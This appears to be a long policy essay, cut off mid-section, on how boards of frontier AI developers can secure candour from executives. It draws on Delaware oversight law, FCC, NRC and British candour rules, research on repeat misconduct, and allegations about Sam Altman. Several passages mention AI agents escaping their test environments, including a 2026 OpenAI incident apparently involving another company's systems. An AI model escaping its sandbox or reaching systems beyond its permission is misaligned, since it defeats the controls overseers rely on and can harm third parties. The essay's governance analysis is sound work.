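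The coalition also criticises the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. It calls the document a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework because it lacks the promise to stop developing a model that reaches Critical capability. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach of the framework it files under state law, so breaking the stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework may carry no legal penalty. The coalition wants OpenAI to disclose how the SSC learned of each incident, how it responded, and whether it reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

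### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI has responded more to the incident than to the question of staff. It says it now checks its agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely during training and can stop an unsafe test faster. It also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The coalition gave it some credit for this but complained that it was updating its rules only after a serious accident.

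In September OpenAI introduced a procedure for investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Employees can flag an incident to the company's safety and alignment teams, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Those teams are part of management, so the procedure would help the SSC more if employees could also report to the committee directly.

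Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began working inside OpenAI in November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents them as independent evaluators of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, and their protocols provide for discussions with employees. They could give the committee facts that do not pass through executives, provided it sees their findings before management edits them.

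The agreements also require OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain found that it had published none by September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The report is late if the year runs from the restructuring of 28 October 2025, but if OpenAI counts by calendar year, it has until the end of December. The agreements do not require the report to describe the SSC's work, which is what the coalition most wants to read about.

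### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus explains in detail who elects its directors, but Stokel-Walker found that it does not make clear who decides whether to release a dangerous model.

Under Delaware law, the board directs the company's business, so a majority of Anthropic's directors could take over any release decision. Until they do, management decides by default. The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but the policy did not require either body's consent. Anthropic has since revised the policy, which it can do without asking a regulator.

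A director at Anthropic who wanted to stop a launch would need to persuade three others, or hope that the chief executive backed down. At OpenAI, a committee can halt a release without persuading the company's board. Anthropic may still handle a particular launch better, because formal powers are little guide to how carefully people use them. But its investors and the public have less information to judge by.

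### The duty to keep a reporting system

Delaware law also requires directors to try to find out what is going wrong. The rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company, and the state's Supreme Court restated it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Under it, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they completely fail to set up a system that brings them information about the company's risks, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore the information it provides. A shareholder has to show bad faith, not just bad luck or poor judgement, so most of these suits fail.

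*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about contaminated ice cream, made the duty more demanding where one risk is central to the business. The company, Blue Bell, made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical". The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the board allegedly had no committee on food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

The Boeing case applied this to aircraft. Two of the company's 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors. According to their complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not regularly discuss it. Managers decided when to tell the directors about safety, and mostly did so in connection with production and sales. Employees had raised concerns internally, but the company had no system for passing them to the board.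 After the first crash, the directors accepted the chief executive's assurances that the plane was safe.

In September 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the main claims against the directors to go ahead. Managers had sometimes mentioned safety to the board, but she said the directors needed their own process requiring this. She was ruling on allegations, and the case settled before trial. The directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement, and the directors did not admit wrongdoing.

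OpenAI's board looks well prepared compared with Boeing's as the complaint described it. It has a safety committee, a chair who receives safety information and a record of asking for more. (The committee belongs to the foundation's board and the company's directors owe the duty to its stockholders, but most of the same people sit on both boards.) A shareholder who sued over Hugging Face would probably struggle to prove that no system existed. It would be equally hard to prove that directors had ignored warnings if those warnings never got past the engineers. The law is fairly lenient towards directors who set up a reasonable system and then receive no warnings through it.

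How far the duty covers AI risk is also uncertain. Delaware's judges apply it most readily to breaches of the law and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks. Food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety regulations, but American law regulates the testing of AI models much less. But breaking into another company's computers is normally illegal, so a board that ignored repeated escapes by its agents would be at greater legal risk than one that misjudged a remote catastrophe.

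In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that a company's officers share its directors' duty of oversight and must report serious warning signs upwards. An on-call engineer is not an officer, but an executive who learned that agents had escaped their test environment, saw how serious it was and deliberately kept it from the board could be personally liable.

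## What candour means and how other fields test for it

Candour means telling decision-makers what they need to know, including what is unwelcome, accurately, in time and without being asked. Directors depend on it because they cannot ask about an accident they have never heard of. An executive who reports a failed safety test the day after the board approves a release may be accurate, but he is too late. Putting the failure in an appendix to a 300-page board paper, in the hope that nobody reads that far, also falls short of candour.

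People can be candid only about what they know or could find out with reasonable effort. An executive whose monitoring tools miss an accident may be running the company badly, but he isn't hiding it from the board. He does fail to be candid if he avoids looking because he suspects what he would find.

### Honesty, transparency and being right

Honesty here means saying nothing false. In *Can We Be Honest* (2026), an interview with Miller's Book Review, the philosopher Christian Miller uses the word more broadly and counts misdirection, hypocrisy and even stealing as dishonesty. The narrow sense is more useful for judging executives, because they can mislead a board using only true statements, and it helps to have a separate word for that.

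Transparency means making information public, which is different from being candid with the board. A developer can publish long safety reports while its executives keep one awkward fact from the directors. Executives who tell the directors everything are candid with them even if the developer publishes almost nothing, though the public may have good reason to object to that secrecy.

Candour requires an executive to give the board a fair account of the evidence and of her doubts about it. She can do this and still be wrong, and the board may still make a bad decision. Concealing a serious warning is a failure of candour even if nothing goes wrong.

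### Four hard cases

Suppose an executive keeps a new training method secret from the public but explains it to the board, including the safety problems it causes. He is being candid, because the directors, unlike competitors, decide whether to use the method. He would stop being candid if he cited commercial secrecy to withhold the problems from the safety committee.

A near miss is harder to judge. If a model gets out of its test environment, an engineer shuts it down before it does harm, and the executive in charge never mentions it, she has said nothing false. But if the directors are about to approve more tests of the same kind, they need to know that the controls failed, and her silence is a lapse of candour. She may have made an error of judgement, sincerely thinking the escape trivial. That explanation becomes less convincing if she makes the same error repeatedly and always in the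 company's favour.

An executive might also tell one director that the safety team has finished its tests and another that the tests are still running. Unless the team finished between the two conversations, he has told at least one of them something false. This can do more damage than telling every director the same lie, because directors decide together and may argue for weeks without realising that they are working from different facts. An executive can also mislead directors with two accounts that are both true. For example, the safety team may have approved a model on condition that it gets two more months to work on the safeguards. An executive who mentions only the approval to one director and only the condition to another is honest in the narrow sense that he says nothing false, but he is not candid.

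Finally, suppose an executive confidently predicts that a model will not be able to carry out cyberattacks before next year, and it does so in March. Her candour depends on whether she passed on her own staff's contrary predictions and told the board when early results began to contradict hers. Her confidence alone is not evidence that she lacked candour.

### Broadcasting licences in the United States

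The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American radio and television stations. It cannot watch thousands of them closely, so it relies on what they tell it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Truthful and accurate statements to the Commission* (2003) forbids anyone in an investigation or a licensing case from intentionally giving the commission incorrect material facts, or intentionally omitting facts needed to keep a statement from being misleading. A fact is material if it is important to the question the commission has to decide.

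The FCC uses "lack of candour" to mean omitting information with intent to deceive. FCC's *Truthful Statements* (2002) proposed to cover negligence too. The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2003), covers negligence only in written statements, which people must have "a reasonable basis" for believing. A company therefore has to check a letter before sending it, but an executive who makes an honest mistake in conversation does not break the rule.

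The FCC left general rulemaking out of its candour rule because it did not want arguments about truthfulness to hinder debate on policy. Under a similar rule for AI, an executive would face a penalty for misleading officials investigating an accident, but not for giving a misleading picture of the industry during a consultation on new regulations.

The rule on truthful statements also doesn't require people who have made no statement to volunteer information. A separate FCC rule partly covers such cases by requiring applicants to keep pending applications up to date. The broadcaster RKO General lost its Boston television licence for not telling the FCC that the federal securities regulator was investigating its parent company, General Tire. RKO complained that it had not had a fair chance to answer the charge of lack of candour, but in 1981 a federal appeals court upheld the loss of the licence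 on that charge alone. The court rejected the FCC's other grounds and sent the cases of two other RKO stations back to the commission.

### Nuclear licences in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further in *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), which requires whatever a nuclear operator gives the commission to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". An operator can breach this without meaning to deceive anyone. It must also volunteer, within two working days, any information it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety.

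This is the closest of these rules to the full definition of candour, but an operator breaks the duty to volunteer information only if it has recognised that the information is significant. If OpenAI had been under such a rule in June 2026, it might have had nothing to report, because its engineers had decided that the agents' escape did not justify stopping the tests.

The NRC also considers character. NRC (1993) held that a plant's licence may pass only to a company with the "character and competence" to give adequate assurance of safety. In NRC's *In the Matter of Georgia Institute of Technology* (1995), the group Georgians Against Nuclear Energy opposed renewing the licence for a university's research reactor. It alleged that the reactor's director had withheld information about a contamination incident in 1987, and that a safety officer who reported the incident had later been demoted.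 The university and the NRC's staff replied that the commission had investigated and resolved the incident years before. The commission allowed the matter to go to a hearing. It explained that a licensing decision is in effect a prediction, and that managers' past performance may inform that prediction if it bears on the licence under review. NRC's *In the Matter of Georgia Institute of Technology* (1997) records that a licensing board authorised a 20-year renewal.

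To punish an individual, the NRC has to prove more than an inaccurate statement. David Geisen was a manager of design engineering at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio where acid had eaten deep into the reactor's steel lid. In January 2006 the NRC's staff immediately barred him from licensed nuclear work. According to the NRC's *In the Matter of David Geisen* (2006), the staff had concluded that he knew about the lid's degraded condition, and accused him of knowingly helping to mislead the commission about it. Geisen denied deliberate misconduct and argued that showing he had been aware of particular facts was not enough.

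A federal jury convicted Geisen in 2007 of concealing facts from the NRC and making false statements to it, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. Yet in 2009 a majority of the NRC's licensing board set aside the ban, and the commission agreed in 2010. The board had a narrower question to decide. The jury was allowed to convict if Geisen had deliberately avoided learning the truth, but the NRC's staff had accused him of actually knowing it. The board was not persuaded that he did, even though it needed only to think the charge more likely true than not, while the jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

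By then, Geisen had been under the ban for more than three years. NRC's *In the Matter of David Geisen* (2011) refused his claim for over $250,000 in legal costs, partly because the staff's case had been "substantially justified" even though it failed. An agency can act reasonably and still keep someone out of work for years on a charge it cannot prove.

### Senior managers in British finance

In Britain, nobody may take a top post at a bank until the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, approves them. Both regulators apply a fit and proper test, which covers honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. Under its guidance on honesty, the FCA considers whether the person has been "candid and truthful" with regulators in the past. Once in post, a senior manager must disclose anything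 the regulators would reasonably expect to be told, even if nobody asks.

The burden of proof depends on whether a regulator is approving or banning someone. It may approve a candidate only if it is satisfied that the person is fit, so unresolved doubt counts against the candidate. To ban someone, the regulator has to prove its case. An AI board could sensibly make the same distinction, because refusing someone a new seat usually does them less harm than dismissing them in disgrace.

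The FCA fined Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, and banned him from senior posts in the industry over a statement that the bank made on his behalf. In October 2019 Barclays told the FCA in a letter that he had not had a close relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. The FCA decided that Staley had recklessly approved a letter that was misleading about the relationship and about when the two had last been in contact. Staley said the relationship had been professional rather than a personal friendship, and denied acting without integrity. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal, an independent court, upheld the ban but reduced the fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million.

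The FCA had to prove only that Staley was reckless, not that he intended to deceive it. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk that a statement is misleading. This standard is well suited to judging executives, because they approve many letters that other people write. It makes it harder for them to escape responsibility by not reading closely, but it doesn't punish every mistake.

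### Health care in England

England's duty of candour in health care is owed mainly to patients. Hospitals have had to "act in an open and transparent way" with patients and those who act for them since 2014, and other care providers have had to do so since 2015. If an unexpected incident causes serious enough harm, the provider must tell the patient or family as soon as reasonably practicable. It must also give a truthful account, apologise, explain what further enquiries it will make and confirm all this in writing. Scotland and Wales have their own versions of the duty.

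The duty falls on the organisation, not on the doctor who made the mistake, though doctors and nurses have a separate professional duty. A provider can breach the duty without intending to deceive, but it has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to comply. The duty usually doesn't cover mistakes that staff catch before anyone is harmed. This would be a serious omission for an AI developer, because its board most needs to hear about near misses.

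University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust was the first hospital trust prosecuted under the duty of candour. A 91-year-old woman had died after a procedure tore her oesophagus, and the trust did not give her family a proper explanation and apology in reasonable time. It pleaded guilty in 2020. The court fined it £1,600, and costs brought the total to about £12,500. That is trivial for a large hospital, so the bad publicity was probably the greater punishment.

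### The Hillsborough bill

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would extend a duty of candour to British public officials. It is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool football fans died. Police blamed the crowd for mistakes the police had made. The House of Commons passed the bill unanimously in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (2026). Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, one of the most recent accounts, places it at second reading in the House of Lords, with final approval expected before the parliamentary session ends.

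Under the bill, officials would have to act with candour, transparency and frankness in inquiries and investigations. Breaching this duty would be a crime, and so would misleading the public. The government's original bill set a maximum of two years in prison for either offence. Prosecutors would have to prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt in an ordinary criminal court. The bill is not yet in force, so no court has decided a case under it.

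The bill also covers private companies that work under a direct contract with a public authority or have relevant health and safety responsibilities. Mondaq quotes the government's example of a supplier whose defective software harms members of the public. An AI developer that sells a model to a British hospital or ministry could presumably be subject to the duty too, but only once an inquiry or investigation had begun.

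The longest argument was over the intelligence services. In January 2026 the government proposed requiring the head of a service to approve any disclosure by its officers, as Prospect's *Why the Hillsborough law campaigners are right to be resolute* describes. Campaigners objected that this would let the services hide their failures, and they could point to a 2025 High Court finding that MI5, the domestic security service, had misled judges. The government withdrew the proposal. The version the Commons passed covers the services but gives them a secure process for disclosures that could affect national security.

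AI developers have the same problem with trade secrets and dangerous technical details. A safety committee can hear these in private from people who have signed confidentiality agreements. But this works only if the chief executive cannot decide which employees may speak to the committee or what they may tell it.

### How the four regimes investigate and punish

| Regime | Who investigates | Standard of proof | Right to reply | Main sanctions |
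|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC | The commission's staff | More likely than not | Written answer, and a hearing before revocation of a licence | Fine; refusal or loss of a licence |
| NRC | The commission's Office of Investigations | More likely than not | Hearing before a licensing board, then appeal to the commission | Fine; loss of a licence; ban on an individual |
| British finance | The FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority | More likely than not | Written and oral reply, then a fresh hearing at the Upper Tribunal | Refusal of a post; fine; ban |
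| English health care | The Care Quality Commission | Beyond reasonable doubt in a prosecution | Criminal trial | Fine of up to £2,500 for breaching the duty of candour; conditions on the provider's registration |

In each regime, the accused can take the case to someone other than the investigator. This matters because regulators sometimes lose, as the NRC did against Geisen, or win only part of what they wanted, as the FCC did against RKO.

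### What a safety board could borrow

No regulator in the United States, Britain or the European Union appears to license the executives of AI developers, so a board or controlling shareholder can appoint anyone to run a company that trains the most capable models. The appointee does not have to pass a fit and proper test.

The law already imposes some duties of candour on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But the prohibition applies to the company and does not cover what executives tell their own directors.

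Delaware's company law comes closer. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court let shareholders of Towers Watson, a consulting firm, proceed with a suit against its chief executive. He had allegedly negotiated a merger without telling the board that an investor had proposed a very large increase in his pay at the merged company. The court asked whether the information was important enough to matter in the directors' decision. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the case settled before trial. A safety board could apply the same test to a failed evaluation or a dispute between the safety team and management.

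Boards could adopt much of the rest by contract or in their own rules. The NRC's limit of two working days would be easy to copy, but it would need to cover every escape by a model, not only those someone had recognised as significant. Before a major release, executives could sign a statement that, after making reasonable enquiries, they have told the committee about every unresolved safety objection they know of. This would borrow the FCC's demand for care in written statements and make it harder to give two directors different accounts.

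Britain's rules on hiring senior bank managers would also transfer well. Before appointing one, a bank must ask the candidate's recent employers for references, normally covering the past six years. An AI developer could do the same with the candidate's consent, though former employers outside finance may refuse to give more than dates of employment.

A safety board could not match a regulator's power to investigate. It can order current employees to cooperate, but it generally cannot compel former employees, investors or other companies to give evidence. It also cannot ban anyone from the industry, so a rival can hire an executive whom the board dismissed for concealing an accident. Where a founder controls the votes, as at Meta, the board may not even be able to keep him from running the company.

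The board would also lack an independent court to correct its mistakes. Directors would be judging a colleague whom they may like, fear or want to replace, and someone could use an accusation of poor candour to win an unrelated dispute. They could reduce this danger by hiring an outside investigator, putting specific charges in writing, letting the executive answer them, and then leaving the decision to directors with no close ties to either side. If they had to act sooner, they could take the executive off safety decisions until the investigation ended. That would be less drastic and much easier to undo than the immediate ban the NRC's staff imposed on Geisen.

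## Whether past dishonesty predicts later conduct

British regulators ask whether a candidate for a senior bank post has been candid in the past, because they assume that people tend to behave as they have before. Research in finance mostly supports this assumption. People with a record of misconduct are several times as likely as their colleagues to commit misconduct later. But in any given year most people with a record commit none, and many offenders have no earlier record. Nobody seems to have tested the assumption on the executives of AI developers.

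### Repeat offenders in finance

American financial advisers are unusually easy to study because FINRA, their regulator, publishes their disciplinary records. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted as misconduct final criminal, civil and regulatory cases, job dismissals after allegations, and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award to the customer.

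In an average year, 0.6% of advisers had a new case of misconduct. The rate for advisers who already had a record was 2.4 percentage points higher than for colleagues at the same firm in the same county and year, which made them about five times as likely as the average adviser to have a new case. Of all advisers with any misconduct on record, 27% had more than one case, compared with the roughly 2% expected by chance. An adviser with a new case had an 11% chance of another a year later, which fell to about 4% after five years but was still 1.5% after nine.

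Even a fivefold higher risk was still fairly low, as roughly 97% of advisers with a record had no new case in a given year. Only about 7% of advisers had a record, so these figures imply that advisers with clean records were responsible for around two-thirds of new misconduct.

A record doesn't always prove guilt, because a firm may settle a weak complaint to save legal costs. Customers and regulators may also watch known offenders more closely and so catch them more often. One dispute can produce entries in two years, which would exaggerate repeat offending, but this can hardly explain an effect that lasts nine years. Egan and colleagues got similar results when they counted only clear dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorised trading.

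Later work suggests that even officially deleted complaints help predict misconduct. Financial advisers can ask arbitrators to remove a complaint from their public record. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, found that those who succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

Employers punish misconduct. In the year after a case, 48% of advisers left their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who left after misconduct found another job in the industry within a year, and they tended to join firms that already employed more advisers with misconduct records. Egan and colleagues also found that misconduct was nearly 40% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record. They warn that this is only a correlation, since advisers inclined to misconduct may seek out tolerant bosses.

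### Behaviour outside work

Chief executives are a closer comparison for AI companies than financial advisers, who mostly sell products to households. *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2012) compared 109 American companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of accounting fraud with 109 similar companies. Licensed private investigators searched for the chief executives' legal records, which ranged from speeding tickets to drug and domestic violence charges. At the companies accused of fraud, 20% of chief executives had a record from before the fraud began, compared with 4.5% at the other companies. After allowing for past performance and industry, the yearly risk of fraud was about 120% higher under a chief executive with a record.

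A company with lax controls might both attract reckless executives and suffer more fraud, in which case the executives would not be the cause. To test this, the researchers compared chief executives with finance chiefs within 75 of the companies accused of fraud. The SEC was 42% more likely to name an executive as taking part if that executive had a legal record. Legal records had no clear relation to honest accounting errors, which suggests that the records reflect a willingness to break rules and not just carelessness.

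These percentages are based on few people, about 22 chief executives with records in one group and five in the other. The sample includes only fraud that the SEC detected. Half of the companies were included because of fraud, so the sample cannot show how common fraud is among companies in general, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Davidson, Dey and Smith reached the same main conclusions in the journal version, *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk* (2015). In a later study of insider trading, *Executives' Legal Records and the Deterrent Effect of Corporate Governance* (2020), they found that strong corporate governance restrained executives whose only offences were traffic violations, but did much less to restrain those with serious records.

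Having an affair, unlike speeding, usually involves deceiving someone. In *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019) used customer data that hackers had published from Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs. They matched paying customers to professionals by name and address.

| Group | Paying users among those with misconduct or facing SEC allegations | Paying users in the comparison group |
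|---|---|---|
| 960 Chicago police officers | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| 1,319 financial advisers | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 613 people the SEC had sued | 4.1% | 2.3% (similar financial advisers) |

The study also found that public companies were 5.6 percentage points more likely in a given year to face a shareholder class action or restate their accounts if the chief executive or finance chief had paid to use the site. That is roughly double the average rate of 5.6%. The result held after allowing for executives' legal records, which suggests that infidelity and lawbreaking each have some predictive value of their own.

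But only 47 chief executives and 48 finance chiefs were paying users, and a lawsuit or a restatement doesn't prove that anyone lied. Griffin and colleagues also could not rule out that unethical executives choose certain companies. The website data would be nearly useless for choosing overseers, because about 96–97% of the people in each misconduct group had never paid to use the site. Among financial advisers, paid use also predicted misconduct less well than earlier misconduct did. A board would learn more by asking about a candidate's conduct in previous jobs, which is also far less intrusive than searching stolen data about marriages.

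Dey (2022), who worked on the legal-records research, advises boards to pay attention to how executives behave outside work. This seems reasonable for serious offences, but the evidence is thin for a few speeding tickets, which many honest people have.

### Judging executives by how they speak

A director might prefer to judge what an executive says today. *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012) tested whether counts of certain kinds of words could identify deceptive calls between executives and investors about quarterly results. The study used transcripts from September 2003 to May 2007 and labelled a call deceptive if the company later made a serious correction to its accounts for that period.

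The models in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* detected deception 6–16% better than a random guess. In an earlier version of the paper, the models were right 50–65% of the time. Deceptive chief executives used extremely positive words more often, used fewer words that express anxiety, and referred less often to shareholder value.

Larcker and Zakolyukina call their work exploratory. They assumed that executives knew the accounts were wrong, so a chief executive fooled by the finance department would count as a liar. Executives also rehearse these calls and could learn to avoid suspicious words. The method performed at least as well as models based on accounting figures, so it might help an analyst choose which companies to examine first, but it is much too weak to show that a particular person lied.

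Directors probably can't rely on instinct to tell whether a leader is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined about 200 experiments and found that people correctly told lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Two nuclear operators that hid problems

Accident inquiries give a fuller picture of how managers withhold bad news. One concerned Davis-Besse, the nuclear plant where David Geisen worked. In 2001 the NRC had to decide how soon the plant must shut down so that workers could check the reactor's lid for cracks. The operator, a FirstEnergy subsidiary, wanted to wait, and the NRC let the plant run for about six extra weeks. In March 2002 workers found a damaged area of the lid where acid had left only a thin layer of metal, according to the NRC's history of the incident. The US Congress's audit office called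 this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 (GAO, 2004).

FirstEnergy paid a record $34 million in fines for withholding information from the government, according to Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy acted appropriately over Davis-Besse event, NRC says* (2010). The company said its staff had also failed to connect the warning signs they noticed, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In 1999, for example, workers had to clean corrosion and acid deposits off the Davis-Besse plant's air coolers nine times. The NRC's inspector general also blamed the regulator, concluding that its staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for the operator's finances. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised that finding, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*.

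The operator's later conduct does not clearly show whether it had changed. In 2007 the NRC learned from its own inspectors at the plant that the company had commissioned a new analysis for an insurance dispute. The analysis suggested that the hole could have formed in a few weeks, much faster than the company had earlier told the regulator. But when new cracks appeared in 2010, an NRC team found no evidence of a cover-up, the Toledo Blade reported.

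In 2000 a former General Electric inspector told the Japanese government that Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) had hidden damage at a reactor. Two years later, Japan's nuclear regulator announced 29 suspected cases of false inspection and repair records at three plants, going back to the 1980s. The company's investigation found that engineers had thought the cracks they found were harmless and feared that reporting them would prolong shutdowns. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

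In 2007 TEPCO disclosed many more falsified records that this first investigation had not uncovered. It also said that an unreported, uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction had probably occurred at its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1978. A board that receives one admission of concealment should therefore look for other concealment before closing the matter.

Neither case shows how often managers conceal safety problems, or how much more likely those managers are to have an accident. Suppose that investigators found concealment at all ten plants that had suffered serious accidents. Managers at most of the safe plants might have concealed problems too, but nobody would have looked. To estimate either figure, researchers would need to examine plants chosen without regard to whether they had had accidents. TEPCO's false records came to light without an accident, but they are well known outside Japan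 mainly because Fukushima Daiichi melted down in 2011.

### How often a screen would be wrong

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 candidates for senior posts (5%) would conceal a serious risk from the board. A screen of the candidates' records catches 35 of these 50 (70%) but also wrongly flags 190 of the other 950 (20%). Only 35 of the 225 flagged candidates, or about 16%, would conceal the risk.

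The screen is still useful. A flagged candidate is about three times as likely as the average candidate to conceal the risk, and the share of concealers falls to about 2% among the 775 candidates it clears. But these results depend heavily on how common concealers are, which nobody knows for AI executives. The table shows how the results of the same invented screen change when only that number varies.

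| Candidates who would conceal | Flagged candidates who would conceal | Cleared candidates who would conceal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 16% | 2% |
| 20% | 47% | 9% |

A board with many good candidates for one seat could reasonably pass over anyone the screen flags, because it would lose little by doing so, although most of those it rejected would have done nothing wrong. If it used the same screen to dismiss serving executives as likely concealers, roughly five in six dismissals would be mistaken at the 5% rate.

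The board could make better use of such a weak signal by speaking to a flagged candidate's former subordinates and reading the documents behind an old dispute. If this second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's, it would flag about 63 of the 225 flagged candidates again, and 39% of those would be concealers. It would also wrongly clear ten or eleven of the 35 concealers. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because two former colleagues may repeat the same rumour.

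Legal records would miss far more concealers than the invented screen. If they worked as well for concealment as they did for fraud in the study by Davidson and colleagues, they would wrongly flag 4.5% of the candidates who were not concealers, and about 19% of all flagged candidates would be concealers. They would also miss 40 of the 50 concealers. Rules that make it harder to hide problems, such as giving safety staff direct access to the board, should therefore apply to every executive and not only to those with a record.

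### From finance to AI companies

The findings on finance should apply best to AI executives where the behaviour is similar. An AI executive who misleads the board about a failed safety test is acting much like a chief executive who misleads investors about the accounts. Each withholds information that others need for a decision, and may gain by doing so. An earlier case of misleading a board is therefore likely to predict an AI executive's conduct better than a driving offence or an affair would.

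A record of accidents is weaker evidence. Egan and colleagues compare the advisers they studied with American doctors, who face malpractice cases at a similar rate, roughly 1% a year. But more than half of doctors eventually face one, so a single case is weak evidence about a doctor. Escapes by AI agents may be similar, since several developers reported them in 2026. A board can probably learn more about an executive's candour from whether they reported an escape promptly than from the escape itself.

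The figures from these studies can't be applied directly to the chief executives of AI companies. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so there are too few chief executives for a similar study. A leader may also behave differently in a new post, and psychologists still disagree about how far honesty depends on the person and how far on the situation. Someone who misled one board while fighting for control of a company might have less reason to mislead another.

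AI executives also have no equivalent of FINRA's public register. Outsiders learn about their candour mainly from court testimony, leaked documents and former colleagues, some of whom are now competitors. A screen based on unverified accusations could wrongly flag far more than 20% of honest candidates, so a board would first have to establish what happened.

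## The record of candour at frontier AI developers

There is more public evidence about the candour of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, than about that of any other AI developer's leader. OpenAI's board removed him in 2023 over a lack of candour, and several of Altman's former colleagues testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026. Nobody seems to have questioned the leaders of other developers as closely about their candour, so a shorter list of complaints against them doesn't mean they have been more candid.

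### The removal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving. Its board had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement contained no examples. Four directors had removed him: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. They also removed Greg Brockman, the chair, from the board.

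Much of the staff threatened to leave. Even Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and he said he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). Satya Nadella, whose company Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, openly backed Altman (Fortune, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, 2024). Within days the directors agreed to rehire Altman. He later testified that one of his conditions had been a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

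### Allegations about safety reviews

OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip this review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026).

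Murati's testimony is good evidence that the two accounts differed, but weaker evidence that Altman lied, because he might have misunderstood Kwon or heard what he wanted to hear. Sutskever described what appears to be the same episode in a memo to the directors, but he relied on Murati's screenshots and never spoke to Kwon, so the memo doesn't independently confirm her account. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, dated October 2025, he conceded that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had eventually gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

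Keach Hagey reported two earlier episodes in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. In late 2022, she wrote, Altman told OpenAI's directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned this to OpenAI's directors during a six-hour meeting, and one director then heard about it from an employee in the hallway. The India test was one of the red flags that led to Altman's firing, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

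If Hagey's account is right, the India episode is the clearest example of a leader failing to volunteer bad news. Microsoft ran the test, so Altman may not have been at fault for the breach. But the directors needed to know that a partner had bypassed the safety process, and they had no reason to ask. The claim about the three additions could be a lie or a careless mistake, and a record of what Altman had been told before the meeting would help to show which.

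### Allegations about what he told the directors

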